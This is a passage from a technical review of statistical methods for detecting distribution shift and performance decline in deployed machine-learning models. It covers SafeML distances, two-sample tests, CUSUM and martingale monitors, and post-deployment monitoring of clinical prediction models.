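The paper has better evidence for a looser connection between distance and accuracy. In simulated network traffic that included attacks, accuracy tended to be lower when the distance was larger, over 100 random splits of the data. This supports using the distance as a warning, but engineers who want an accuracy figure have to calibrate the distance on labelled data from their own application. *SafeML* named the KS distance the most effective overall, although the Wasserstein distance gave the closer estimate for four of the five classifiers in the table.

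### How many inputs, and how large a distance

*SafeML* left the buffer size and the alarm threshold to the user. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose both. They trained classifiers on data from a simulated car whose autopilot drove in a safe, moderate or dangerous style. In the dangerous style, the car drove 30 percent above the speed limit, ignored every traffic sign and kept no distance from other cars.

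Farhad and colleagues chose the buffer size by power analysis. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power needs about 15.7/d² samples in each group, so halving the difference quadruples the number of samples needed. The largest requirement for any driving style was 91 samples, which corresponds to a d of about 0.42 at these settings. They multiplied this number by a safety factor of 1.3 and chose 120 samples, or 4 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Whether 4 seconds is soon enough depends on how the system has to respond to a detected shift.

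To set the threshold, they started with the distance between misclassified test data and a sample of the training data, then raised it in small steps and recorded how many good and bad batches still caused an alarm. They counted a batch as bad only if all 120 outputs were wrong, and as good if 96 of the 120 were right. A batch with 60 errors was neither, so the results do not show whether the monitor would detect a classifier that was wrong half the time.

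Even with such an extreme definition, the results were mixed. For moderate driving, every distance except KS had a suitable threshold. For dangerous driving, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. The experiment gave similar results in two other simulated towns.

Sampling noise may explain the trouble with the KS distance. For one of the classifiers, the average KS distance from the training sample, measured over the whole test set, was 0.083 for misclassified data and 0.019 for correctly classified data. But even if the distribution hasn't changed, a batch of 120 independent samples has an average KS distance of about 0.08 from a large reference set, so the noise in one batch is about as large as the signal.

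Farhad and colleagues also tested the method on German traffic signs. Their network classified 99.73 percent of the images correctly, which left too few errors to study, so they removed one type of sign from the training data. The distances then completely separated right answers from wrong ones. However, most of the wrong answers were on images of the missing sign, so this is evidence about how the method handles unfamiliar objects rather than mistakes on familiar ones.

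A year later, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replaced the power formula with repeated random sampling, which does not assume a particular distribution. For the driving data, this raised the number of samples required from 120 to 140. They also replaced the fixed threshold with a curve that converts a batch's distance from the training data into an expected error rate. They fitted the curve using batches with known proportions of right and wrong answers. An engineer can then set a stricter limit near a school than on a motorway.

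This is the calibration that *SafeML* lacked, though it depends on the examples used to fit the curve. After calibration on images with artificial fog and frost, the KS version wrongly rejected no batches with the same corruptions and missed one bad batch. With blurred images, which were not used for calibration, it missed no bad batches, but 5 of its 13 rejections were false. In a separate comparison, the older fixed thresholds missed about 100 bad batches with most distance measures, and the new method missed 15 to 29. The number of bad batches in this comparison differed between methods, so only the direction of the improvement is reliable.

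### Extending the method to images

In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues extended the SafeML method to images by treating every pixel as a feature. For a traffic-sign image of 30 by 30 pixels, the monitor keeps a curve for each of the 900 positions in each of three colours. It calculates a p-value by resampling the data 1,000 times and discards any distance that could easily have arisen by chance.

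For the 60 km/h sign, the network misclassified 15 of 450 test images, and the published maps show where those images differ from the training images. But the researchers already knew which images the network had misclassified. In use, at the same error rate, two buffers of 15 images would contain one misclassified image on average, and the other images would hide its difference from the training images. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that a buffered method may be too slow to detect a sudden shift.

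Comparing pixels position by position also works poorly if the sign is not always in the same place. Farhad and colleagues found that pixel distances separated normal from corrupted images less clearly than features from the network's last layer did. They compressed 100 such features to 11. Using these features makes the method less independent of the model, because they come from the network being monitored.

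*StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) extended the idea to time-series forecasting. In *Q-SafeML* (2025), Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos adapted it to simulated quantum classifiers and compared outputs instead of inputs. Their best distance measure had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, but they used only four datasets, and the result was not statistically significant.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* applies the method to one traffic sign at a time. The monitor compares the image's pixel values with those of training images from the predicted class. It then passes the result to a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence about speed, distance and sensor quality. In one example, an alarm raised the probability of the most critical state from 4 to 54 percent, even though speed and distance were normal.

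This design does not need to wait for a buffer to fill, but it treats the pixels of one image as independent observations. Neighbouring pixels are very similar, and few images have the same mix of colours as their class as a whole, so a very low p-value is weak evidence of an error. The tests focused on images that the network had misclassified, and the monitor also flagged some that the network had classified correctly.

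### Reducing images to a few numbers before testing

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If engineers ran a separate KS test on each at the 5 percent level, a normal batch would produce about 154 false alarms. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For a batch of 120 images, the correction raises the critical distance from 0.125 to about 0.22, which reduces the tests' sensitivity less than one might expect. The larger problem is that engineers can learn little about what an image contains from a single pixel.

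Researchers first reduce each image to a few numbers, then test whether those numbers are distributed differently in the batch and the training data. They can get the numbers from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of pixels that vary most across images. They can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and test the compressed version. A third option, known as black-box shift detection, uses the outputs of the classifier they want to monitor.

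Black-box shift detection has a mathematical basis for label shift. Suppose a detector recognises 90 percent of pedestrians and wrongly reports one in 5 percent of images without pedestrians. If 10 percent of images contain a pedestrian, it answers "pedestrian" for 13.5 percent of all images (9 percent correctly and 4.5 percent by mistake). If 40 percent contain one, it answers "pedestrian" for 39 percent. A change in the proportion of images with pedestrians must change the proportion of "pedestrian" answers, unless the detector is equally likely to give that answer whether or not a pedestrian is present. *MAGDiff* (2023) points out that the method often also works for covariate shift, but without this guarantee.

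Separate KS tests on each number are one way to compare the summaries. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares them all together. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they become more different:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

The constant σ sets how quickly the score falls. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average score between reference inputs + average score between live inputs − 2 × average score between the two sets.

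If the average score is 0.6 within each set and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the distributions are the same, MMD² is close to zero. To find the p-value, a program pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and calculates the fraction of splits with an MMD² at least as large as the original. The method compares every pair of inputs, so doubling the data quadruples the computation.

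A classifier test trains a second model to tell reference inputs from live ones. Engineers train it on half of the data and test it on the other half. If the distribution hasn't changed, the model will do no better than chance, on average. With 120 test inputs, 70 or more correct answers would be significant at the 5 percent level.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses the second model's accuracy to put an upper limit on how much a change in driving conditions could change a performance figure. If the best possible model is right 60 percent of the time, the two distributions differ by at most 0.2. A detector's error rate then cannot differ between them by more than 20 percentage points, as long as the correct answer for each input stays the same. This link to accuracy is better founded than the one in *SafeML*, because it only limits the change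 in accuracy, whereas *SafeML* tries to estimate accuracy from similarity alone. In practice, nobody knows whether a better model exists, and a weak one would make the limit too low.

### The "Failing Loudly" comparison

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. They added noise, rotated or enlarged the images, removed images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool the classifier. Each change affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the eligible images. The table shows how often each combination detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

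| Summary of the image and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier outputs, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Autoencoder with random weights, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Black-box shift detection performed best overall, which is convenient for engineers who already have a classifier. Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the Bonferroni correction. With 100 images, however, even the best method in the table missed more than half of the shifts.

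The averages combine easy and difficult cases. With 100 images, tests on the classifier outputs detected 82 percent of the large shifts but only 14 percent of the small ones. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the detection rate was 25 percent with 100 images and 54 percent with 1,000. The method's guarantee covers label shift, such as the removal of images of one class, but it ensures only that a difference exists, and a small batch may not reveal it. The method detected this removal only 7 percent of the time with 100 images and 70 percent with 10,000.

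Any method that reduces images to a few numbers can also hide a shift, because many different images produce the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen by accident, but they did not offer their method as a defence against an attacker who looks for such images.

### What later work has changed

Research on medical images has weakened the case for relying on classifier outputs alone to detect shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested shift detection on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Classifier outputs worked best for detecting changes in how common a disease was, but poorly for detecting changes in the equipment or the patients. With 250 mammography examinations, tests on outputs detected 25 percent of scanner changes, while MMD tests on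 image features detected at least 80 percent, except when the features came from a network with random weights. On chest X-rays, tests on outputs detected fewer than 5 percent of changes in the proportion of women.

A classifier trained to recognise pneumonia doesn't need information about the scanner, so its features may not retain it. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing features from a network trained on similar images without disease labels, and combining this test with one on the classifier's outputs. The missed scanner changes may have been harmless. But accuracy can fall even when the overall outputs look the same. For example, a classifier that misses ten more tumours and raises ten more false alarms gives the same number of positive results.

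The same paper tries to identify the type of shift. After an alarm, a program estimates how common the disease is in the new images and resamples the reference data to match. If the difference in features disappears, the program attributes the alarm to label shift, meaning a change in how common the disease is. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Knowing the type of shift helps engineers choose a remedy, since adjusting the outputs for a new disease rate can make the model worse if the cause is a new scanner. Engineers still need some knowledge of the likely causes.

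No detector has proved best everywhere. In an earlier comparison on retinal images, summarised by Roschewitz and colleagues, classifier tests and black-box shift detection were more accurate than MMD. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) examined hospitals whose new patients all belong to a subgroup of the original population, so no single image need look unusual. It covers classifier tests and a version of MMD that learns its similarity score from data.

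Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced the "Failing Loudly" detection rates to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then tried five methods on 137.5 million rows of data from an online shop, with artificial shifts added. An approximation to MMD that avoids comparing every pair took a few seconds per batch and detected 80.4 percent of the stronger shifts, with false alarms on 3.2 percent of normal batches. It was unreliable when the shifts altered fewer than 0.6 percent of the rows. The calculation is therefore practical on a large scale, but we can learn little from shop data about detection rates for a camera.

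### Where batch tests go wrong

The tests assume that the samples are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. If each frame's brightness has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous frame's, and the correlation fades steadily over longer intervals, then 120 frames determine the average brightness about as well as 6 independent images. With 6 images, the critical KS distance is more than 0.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.125 will often raise false alarms during ordinary driving. Farhad and colleagues' 4-second buffer has this weakness if an engineer treats its 120 frames as independent samples.

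Engineers can sample frames less often, but then a batch takes longer to collect. They can also set the limit by comparing many complete, uneventful drives with the reference data, so that it reflects how much normal drives differ. Roschewitz and colleagues had a similar problem with mammograms, which come in sets of four per examination. They kept each set together when shuffling the data, because splitting the sets would have caused too many false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues left dependence between successive inputs as an open problem. Repeated testing over time also adds false alarms.

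Separate tests on each feature cannot detect a change in how the features relate to one another. Suppose a car's images are normally bright by day and dark at night, and a fault reverses this. If the car drives equally often by day and by night, the distributions of brightness and time of day stay the same, but almost every combination of the two is new. MMD and classifier tests compare whole inputs, so they can detect such a change if they have enough data and the summary preserves the relationship.

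An unsuitable feature can also make an alarm meaningless. In the shop data, the KS method raised an alarm on every batch, even those without a shift. Pullu and colleagues traced this to columns that resembled identification numbers, combined with different sampling of the reference and live data. If the reference sample covers all the serial numbers and each live batch covers a short run of them, the gap is close to 1 even when nothing important has changed. A frame counter or a satellite position could have the same effect in a car.

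With large batches, the problem is instead that a test can detect shifts too small to matter. *PTED* (2026), which introduces another two-sample test, notes that larger samples make every method more sensitive. With a million live images and a million reference images, the critical KS distance is about 0.002. In the camera example, a brightness change of a tenth of a unit would cause an alarm, although it would hardly affect any detector. Engineers therefore also need a minimum distance that matters in practice, which they cannot get from the p-value.

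Rabanser and colleagues found harmless differences even in standard research data. Their tests detected a shift between the official training and test sets of a standard collection of handwritten digits, which researchers had generally treated as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected significance threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the classifier still performed well. In another test, the reference data showed objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The tests correctly detected the difference, but accuracy did not fall.

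To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggested using the second model from the classifier test to select the inputs that look most unlike the reference data. People then label those inputs, and engineers check how many the original classifier got right. In their experiments, this approximated the true accuracy well with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. For a batch of 10,000 images, that means labeling 10 to 100, which is practical for a hospital investigating a new scanner but not for a car in traffic.

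## Monitoring a continuous stream for gradual change

Repeating a batch test all day produces far too many false alarms. A monitor with Farhad and colleagues' 120-frame buffer completes a batch every 4 seconds, or 900 batches an hour. If it tests each batch at the 5 percent level, it will raise about 45 false alarms an hour when nothing has changed.

Engineers can make each test stricter, but it will then detect only larger changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent over an unlimited run, they have to divide the 5 percent among all the tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider a division that gives the i-th test a share of 6/(π²i²). After an hour, the 900th test may raise an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.00000004. For a batch of 120 images, this raises the critical Kolmogorov-Smirnov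 distance from 0.125 to about 0.27, and it keeps rising with every test. Each test also ignores all earlier batches, so a small change that persists for hours may never cause an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the effect of repeated checks on an ordinary lower confidence bound for an average, with a permitted error rate of 10 percent. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as up to 1,000 observations arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon exceeded 10 percent. Sequential tests solve this problem and also accumulate evidence across inputs.

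### A bet that fog has become more common

Suppose that fog normally appears in 1 percent of a camera's frames, and engineers want to know if the share has risen to 20 percent. They can imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the increase. Each frame multiplies the gambler's wealth by the frame's probability under the new share divided by its probability under the old one:

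- foggy frame: 0.20 / 0.01 = 20
- clear frame: 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81

If the share is still 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.81, which is 1 after rounding, so the bet is fair. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. Statisticians call it a test martingale if it starts at 1 and never becomes negative.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. A fair game cannot raise expected wealth above the initial one unit. If the gambler reaches 100 with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least 100p to expected wealth, so p is at most 1 percent. This limit holds for the whole run, however long it lasts and however often engineers check it.

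If the share of fog rises to 20 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 20 + 0.8 × ln 0.81, or about 0.43 per frame. An alarm at 100 requires total growth of ln 100, or about 4.6, and dividing this by 0.43 gives an estimate of about 11 frames. If the frames are independent, the exact average is closer to 13, because the wealth can cross 100 only on a foggy frame and usually jumps well past it.

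### When the change comes late

This calculation assumes that the betting starts when the fog begins. During normal operation, the gambler's wealth almost always shrinks, and its average stays at 1 only because of rare lucky runs. The logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.18 per frame. After 1,000 normal frames, the gambler would typically need about 430 frames of fog to reach 100.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this delay. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It adds up the logarithms of the multipliers and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

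C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + ln(multiplier at time t))

When fog arrives, the total is at or near zero, so the delay stays short. However, each reset gives the gambler new money, so Ville's inequality no longer covers the whole run. The guarantee is instead a minimum on the average time until a false alarm, called the average run length. An alarm threshold of ln 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 frames, which is only 10 seconds at ten frames a second. A threshold of ln 1,000,000 guarantees an average of at least a million frames, or about 28 hours. Raising the threshold this way only triples the detection delay, to a little over 30 frames, because the delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, which rises from 4.6 to 13.8.

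The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure has the same kind of guarantee. It starts a new gambler at every frame and adds up their wealth.

Engineers can also keep the guarantee for the whole run by dividing the original unit of money among bets that start at different frames. They might reserve 1/(k(k + 1)) of it for the bet that starts at frame k, since these amounts add up to 1. If the fog arrives after an hour, or 36,000 frames, the bet that starts then has less than a billionth of the money, but it still reaches the threshold after about 60 frames, or 6 seconds.

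### Unknown shares and dependent frames

Engineers rarely know in advance how common fog will become. A bet on 20 percent tends to lose money if the new share is below about 6.6 percent, so it could miss a rise from 1 to 5 percent. Engineers can instead divide the initial money equally among bets on, say, 3, 5, 20 and 50 percent. If the new share is 20 percent, the quarter of the money on that bet has to grow 400-fold, which takes about 14 frames instead of 11.

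They also need the correct rate for normal operation. If fog has always appeared in 2 percent of frames, the average multiplier is about 1.19, so the bet is not fair and the 1 percent limit on false alarms does not hold.

Dependence between frames causes a bigger problem. Suppose fog still fills 1 percent of frames but arrives in patches of 100 frames. The second foggy frame in a patch brings the CUSUM total to about ln 400, so every patch causes an alarm. Ville's inequality allows dependent frames, but each bet must be fair given everything that came before. If a foggy frame is almost always followed by another, a fair bet on the second can hardly increase the gambler's wealth.

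Engineers therefore have to model how frames depend on one another or use fewer of them. If they take one frame from each drive, the frames may be close to independent, but the average delay becomes 11 to 13 drives instead of about a second.

### Betting on ranks

Engineers can use conformal test martingales without knowing the distribution of normal inputs. They choose a score for how strange an input is, such as its distance from the nearest reference image, and rank each new input's score among the scores of stored examples. The conformal p-value is roughly the share of scores at least as high as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the inputs is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the distribution.

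Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use multipliers of the form

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. When ε is −1, the gambler bets on strange inputs. A p-value of 0.03 multiplies the wealth by 1.47, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. No single input can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5, so an alarm at 100 needs at least 12 inputs.

The limit on false alarms holds for any exchangeable data, but sensitivity to change depends on the score. For example, a score based on the distance between raw images may hardly change when the scene does. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that these martingales respond to any departure from the old distribution, even a harmless one.

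### Guessing which image is newer

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) replaces the strangeness score with a small neural network. The network receives two images in random order, one from past data and one new, and predicts which is newer. As in a classifier test, it will be right only half the time if nothing has changed. A correct prediction multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent. After each prediction, the monitor adds the new image to its recent data and continues training the network.

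Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the centre of a taxiway or runway. Each taxiing run produced about 30 similar images, so they used only one per run. They trained the monitor on morning and afternoon images, then gave it the evening images in chronological order.

| Monitor | Average runs until alarm | Shifts missed in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials with no shift |
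|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Conformal, raw images | 161.2 | 34 | 2 |
| Conformal, network features | 37.4 | 1 | 1 |

With these multipliers, even a network that was always right would need 13 guesses to reach 100, so an average of 14.5 is close to the minimum. The early evening images looked very similar to the afternoon ones, but the network could still tell them apart.

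In a laboratory test, a floating robot used a camera to approach a docking target. The researchers covered a little more of the target with a white strip after each attempt. The recency monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither conformal monitor raised an alarm before the failure.

These results support using the method to detect gradual changes over repeated tasks. A single aircraft would have to taxi about 14 times before the alarm, though a fleet would complete that many runs sooner. Luo and colleagues state that the method is not meant to trigger an emergency response to a sudden event within a run. Both simulated shifts, to evening light and to a tilted camera, made the aircraft leave the runway, so the trials do not show how often the monitor would raise an alarm over a harmless change.

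### Finding the cause

An alarm is more useful if it also suggests a repair. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo et al., 2024) describes running separate recency monitors on different parts of the same system, including one for the camera images and another for the network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. A worn sensor should change the images first, while a new airport should also change the estimates because the aircraft follows a different path.

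In the simulator, the image monitor detected sensor noise after an average of 14.9 steps, and the output monitor detected a new airport after 21.7. The conformal versions took 38.1 and 62.8 steps. Hindy and colleagues then measured how much each repair reduced the network's mean squared error, which was 0.17 before the shift.

| Response | Error after sensor noise | Error after move to new airport |
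|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain on all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Repair meant for the other cause | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Repair meant for this cause | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The correct repair for noise was to replace the sensor. After the move to the new airport, the correct repair was to retrain with extra weight on recent images, and replacing the sensor barely helped.

Most shifts eventually affect several monitors, so the diagnosis depends on which one raises an alarm first. When the researchers added a brightness monitor, it responded first to a brightness change in 89 percent of trials, and the sensor monitor responded first in the rest. Every extra monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor's false-alarm probability is limited to 1 percent, three together can have a false-alarm probability of up to 3 percent. Monitors can identify only causes that engineers have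 anticipated.

### Tracking the error rate directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when the model has become worse. Their method needs correct answers (labels), which may arrive after a delay. Engineers first use labelled data to calculate an upper limit for the model's normal error rate. As new labels arrive, the engineers calculate lower limits for its average error rate since deployment. These lower limits form a confidence sequence, which means they are all valid at once with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm if the latest lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

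Suppose the model got 10 percent of 1,000 test inputs wrong. In the paper's simulation, that sample size adds about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm only when engineers can be confident that the average error rate exceeds 17.5 percent. The limit on false alarms covers the whole run and applies to any type of shift, but it requires independent inputs and an error measure with a fixed maximum.

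The harm a change caused was not always obvious from the images. In a test with distorted handwritten digits, moving the digits sideways or up and down looked mildest to a person but harmed the network most. In another test, the model gave a set of possible answers for each photograph, and only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently made the sets miss the correct answer too often.

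An average over the whole run can respond slowly to a late change. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of its first 10,000 inputs wrong and 15 percent of all later ones. Its average error rate will not exceed 10 percent until it has processed another 10,000 inputs, even without statistical uncertainty. Engineers can reduce this delay by starting a new test at regular intervals, as CUSUM effectively does, but the guarantee then applies to the average run length instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

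Luo and colleagues argue the opposite, that waiting for errors can mean acting too late. For example, a bolt may loosen gradually while the machine works normally, then fall out. An input monitor might detect the movement before the failure. This is a good reason to use input alarms for inspection and maintenance, but the error rate is better evidence of whether the model is already doing harm.

*WATCH* combines the two kinds of monitoring. One martingale compares only the inputs. If it grows large, the program estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and gives matching calibration examples more weight. The main martingale uses labels to check whether the model's errors are still normal after this adjustment. If both raise alarms, the inputs have probably changed too much for the adjustment to work. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the cause is probably concept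 shift.

Prinster and colleagues compared their martingale with a method from Podkopaev and Ramdas on simulated concept shifts, with the same 1 percent limit on false alarms for both.

| Data | *WATCH*: average delay | Error tracking: average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 inputs | 537 inputs |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 inputs | 603 inputs |
| Superconductors | 173 inputs | 803 inputs |

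An ordinary conformal martingale was about as fast as *WATCH*, so the speed of *WATCH* did not come from its weighting. The weighting reduced unnecessary alarms. The gap in speed was also much smaller when the methods guaranteed only an average run length, and both then took about 155 inputs on the bicycle data.

The first versions of the paper omitted an assumption from a central theorem, an error that Prinster and colleagues later corrected. The theorem assumes that a new input may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The correction does not affect their experiments, but it could matter to an engineer who applies the theorem to a sequence in which recent inputs influence the next one.

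### Estimating harm with few labels or none

Inputs alone cannot reveal pure concept shift, so without labels, engineers can detect harm only by assuming something about the shift or the model. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes label shift. Under that assumption, a lasting rise in "pedestrian" answers indicates that pedestrians have become more common, but this conclusion may be wrong if pedestrians have also started to look different. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that suitable assumptions can extend label-free detection beyond covariate shift.

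In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. The predictions can be imprecise, as long as a threshold on them separates most large errors from small ones. For example, suppose the second model flags 10 percent of the calibration inputs, 8 percent correctly and 2 percent falsely. If it later flags 18 percent of inputs, and false flags have not become more common, engineers can infer that at least 16 percent have large errors. The paper's stronger test compares this 16 percent with the original 8 percent and allows for sampling error.

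The assumption about false flags fails if the new inputs look difficult but the model handles them well. The method also misses pure concept shift.

Amoukou and colleagues detected 83 percent of the harmful artificial shifts in four datasets, and 11 percent of their alarms were false. They also trained income-prediction models on one state's US census data from 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48 percent of the harmful natural shifts in this test, and 2 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors without the threshold detected only 1 percent.

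A few labels remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to label the unlabelled inputs and corrects the bias in these artificial labels using a small set of inputs with real labels. Suppose the artificial labels give the monitored model an error rate of 8 percent on the unlabelled inputs. On the small set, they give 7 percent, but the real labels give 10 percent. The corrected estimate is 8 + (10 − 7), or 11 percent. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a better second model makes it less variable.

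The experiments used one real label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. As the researchers added noise to images, the average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the real labels raised one at about step 800. The label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm during the experiment. In a test with a language model, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the method that used only real labels. The unlabelled inputs therefore shortened the delay by only 12 to 20 percent. The standard settings also allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, far higher than the 1 percent in the martingale experiments.

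### Evidence from medical data

Hospitals keep dated records and eventually learn many of the outcomes, so researchers can check whether a change in patients also reduced accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) does this with D3M, a method that measures disagreement between plausible versions of the same model. The versions should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. During training, D3M learns a range of outputs for the network's last layer. For each batch, it samples many sets of predictions from this range and records the largest share of predictions in any one set that differ from the model's normal answers. It raises an alarm if this share is higher than in nearly all normal batches.

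The table combines these results with those from *WATCH*. The percentages are detection rates for batches of 50 inputs.

| Data | Change | Did performance fall? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | different hospitals | yes | D3M 69%, classifier test 98% |
| Lymph-node slides | different staining and imaging | yes | D3M 99%, classifier outputs 87% |
| Hospital patients, risk of death within 14 days | later admissions, from 2018 | hardly | D3M raised few alarms |
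| The same hospital data | more patients outside the training ages of 18 to 52 | yes | all methods detected it |
| Medical spending survey | simulated mild change in inputs | no | ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, *WATCH* did not |
| The same survey | simulated concept shift | yes | *WATCH* raised an alarm, its input monitor did not |

The later hospital admissions are the most realistic case of gradual change. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on successive half-years. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also do well on this test, so the age experiment is a necessary check. But the age shift was large and artificial, and every method detected it, so it does not show which method would best detect a slow decline.

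D3M was less reliable with small batches. It detected 38 percent of the heart disease shifts when given 10 patients and 25 percent when given 20, and the results varied greatly between training runs. D3M also tests each batch separately, so a hospital that ran it every week at the 5 percent level could expect between two and three false alarms in a year with no shift.

The reverse happened in the spending survey, where the inputs looked normal but the model became worse. That concept shift was simulated, but Prinster and colleagues describe how a similar shift could affect a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a new strain is especially severe in children, a model that uses age will underestimate their risk even though the mix of patients' ages has not changed.

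### The case for routine monitoring in hospitals

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should monitor predictive models with tests that have stated error rates. It cites a review which found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Current checks are often manual and occasional, so patients may be harmed before clinicians notice that a model's performance has declined.

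They propose to test first whether the data have changed, and then whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a clinically important amount. They also recommend looking for changes in which patients the model gets wrong, because the average error rate can hide these changes. If errors rise from 10 to 50 percent in a group that makes up 5 percent of patients, the overall error rate rises by only 2 percentage points, and a monitor with a tolerance of 5 points would not raise an alarm.

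The argument for stated error rates is strong, but Dolin and colleagues' case for preferring two-sample tests to conformal martingales is less convincing. They object that martingales assume exchangeable data, and hospital data are rarely exchangeable because patients at the same site or on the same treatment tend to resemble one another. Yet all the two-sample tests they list assume independent samples from one distribution, which is an even stronger condition. A hospital that repeats these tests every week also needs to correct for repeated testing, while a martingale has that correction built in.

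Delayed labels are a practical difficulty for either approach. If a model predicts death within 14 days, a patient's survival can't be confirmed until the 14 days have passed. Suppose a hospital admits 20 suitable patients a day and the monitor needs 116 labels, as *WATCH* did on average in the spending data. An alarm would then come about 20 days after the change, with about six days to admit enough patients and 14 to confirm the last outcomes. The hospital also has to wait the full 14 days before using any patient's label, even if the patient dies sooner. Deaths are known before survivals, so using labels as they arrive would at first make mortality look far too high.

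Dolin and colleagues discuss using substitutes for the real outcome, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These are available sooner, but they can be inaccurate, and their relationship to the real outcome may change.

Treatment can also change the outcome that the model predicted. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and a model correctly flags 80 of them. Doctors treat those 80 and prevent 40 of the cases. The records then show 60 cases, of which the model flagged 40, so it appears to have found 67 percent of cases instead of 80 percent. The 40 patients who avoided sepsis look like false alarms. The model's measured error rate rises as doctors prevent more cases, so a monitor of that rate may raise an alarm because the model is helping. If engineers then retrain the model on these records, it may learn to rate such patients as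 low risk.

Hospitals can record which alerts led to treatment and estimate what would have happened without treatment, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how doctors chose whom to treat. Withholding some alerts at random would give a direct comparison, but some patients would then miss a warning that could save them.

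## Deciding whether a single input can be trusted

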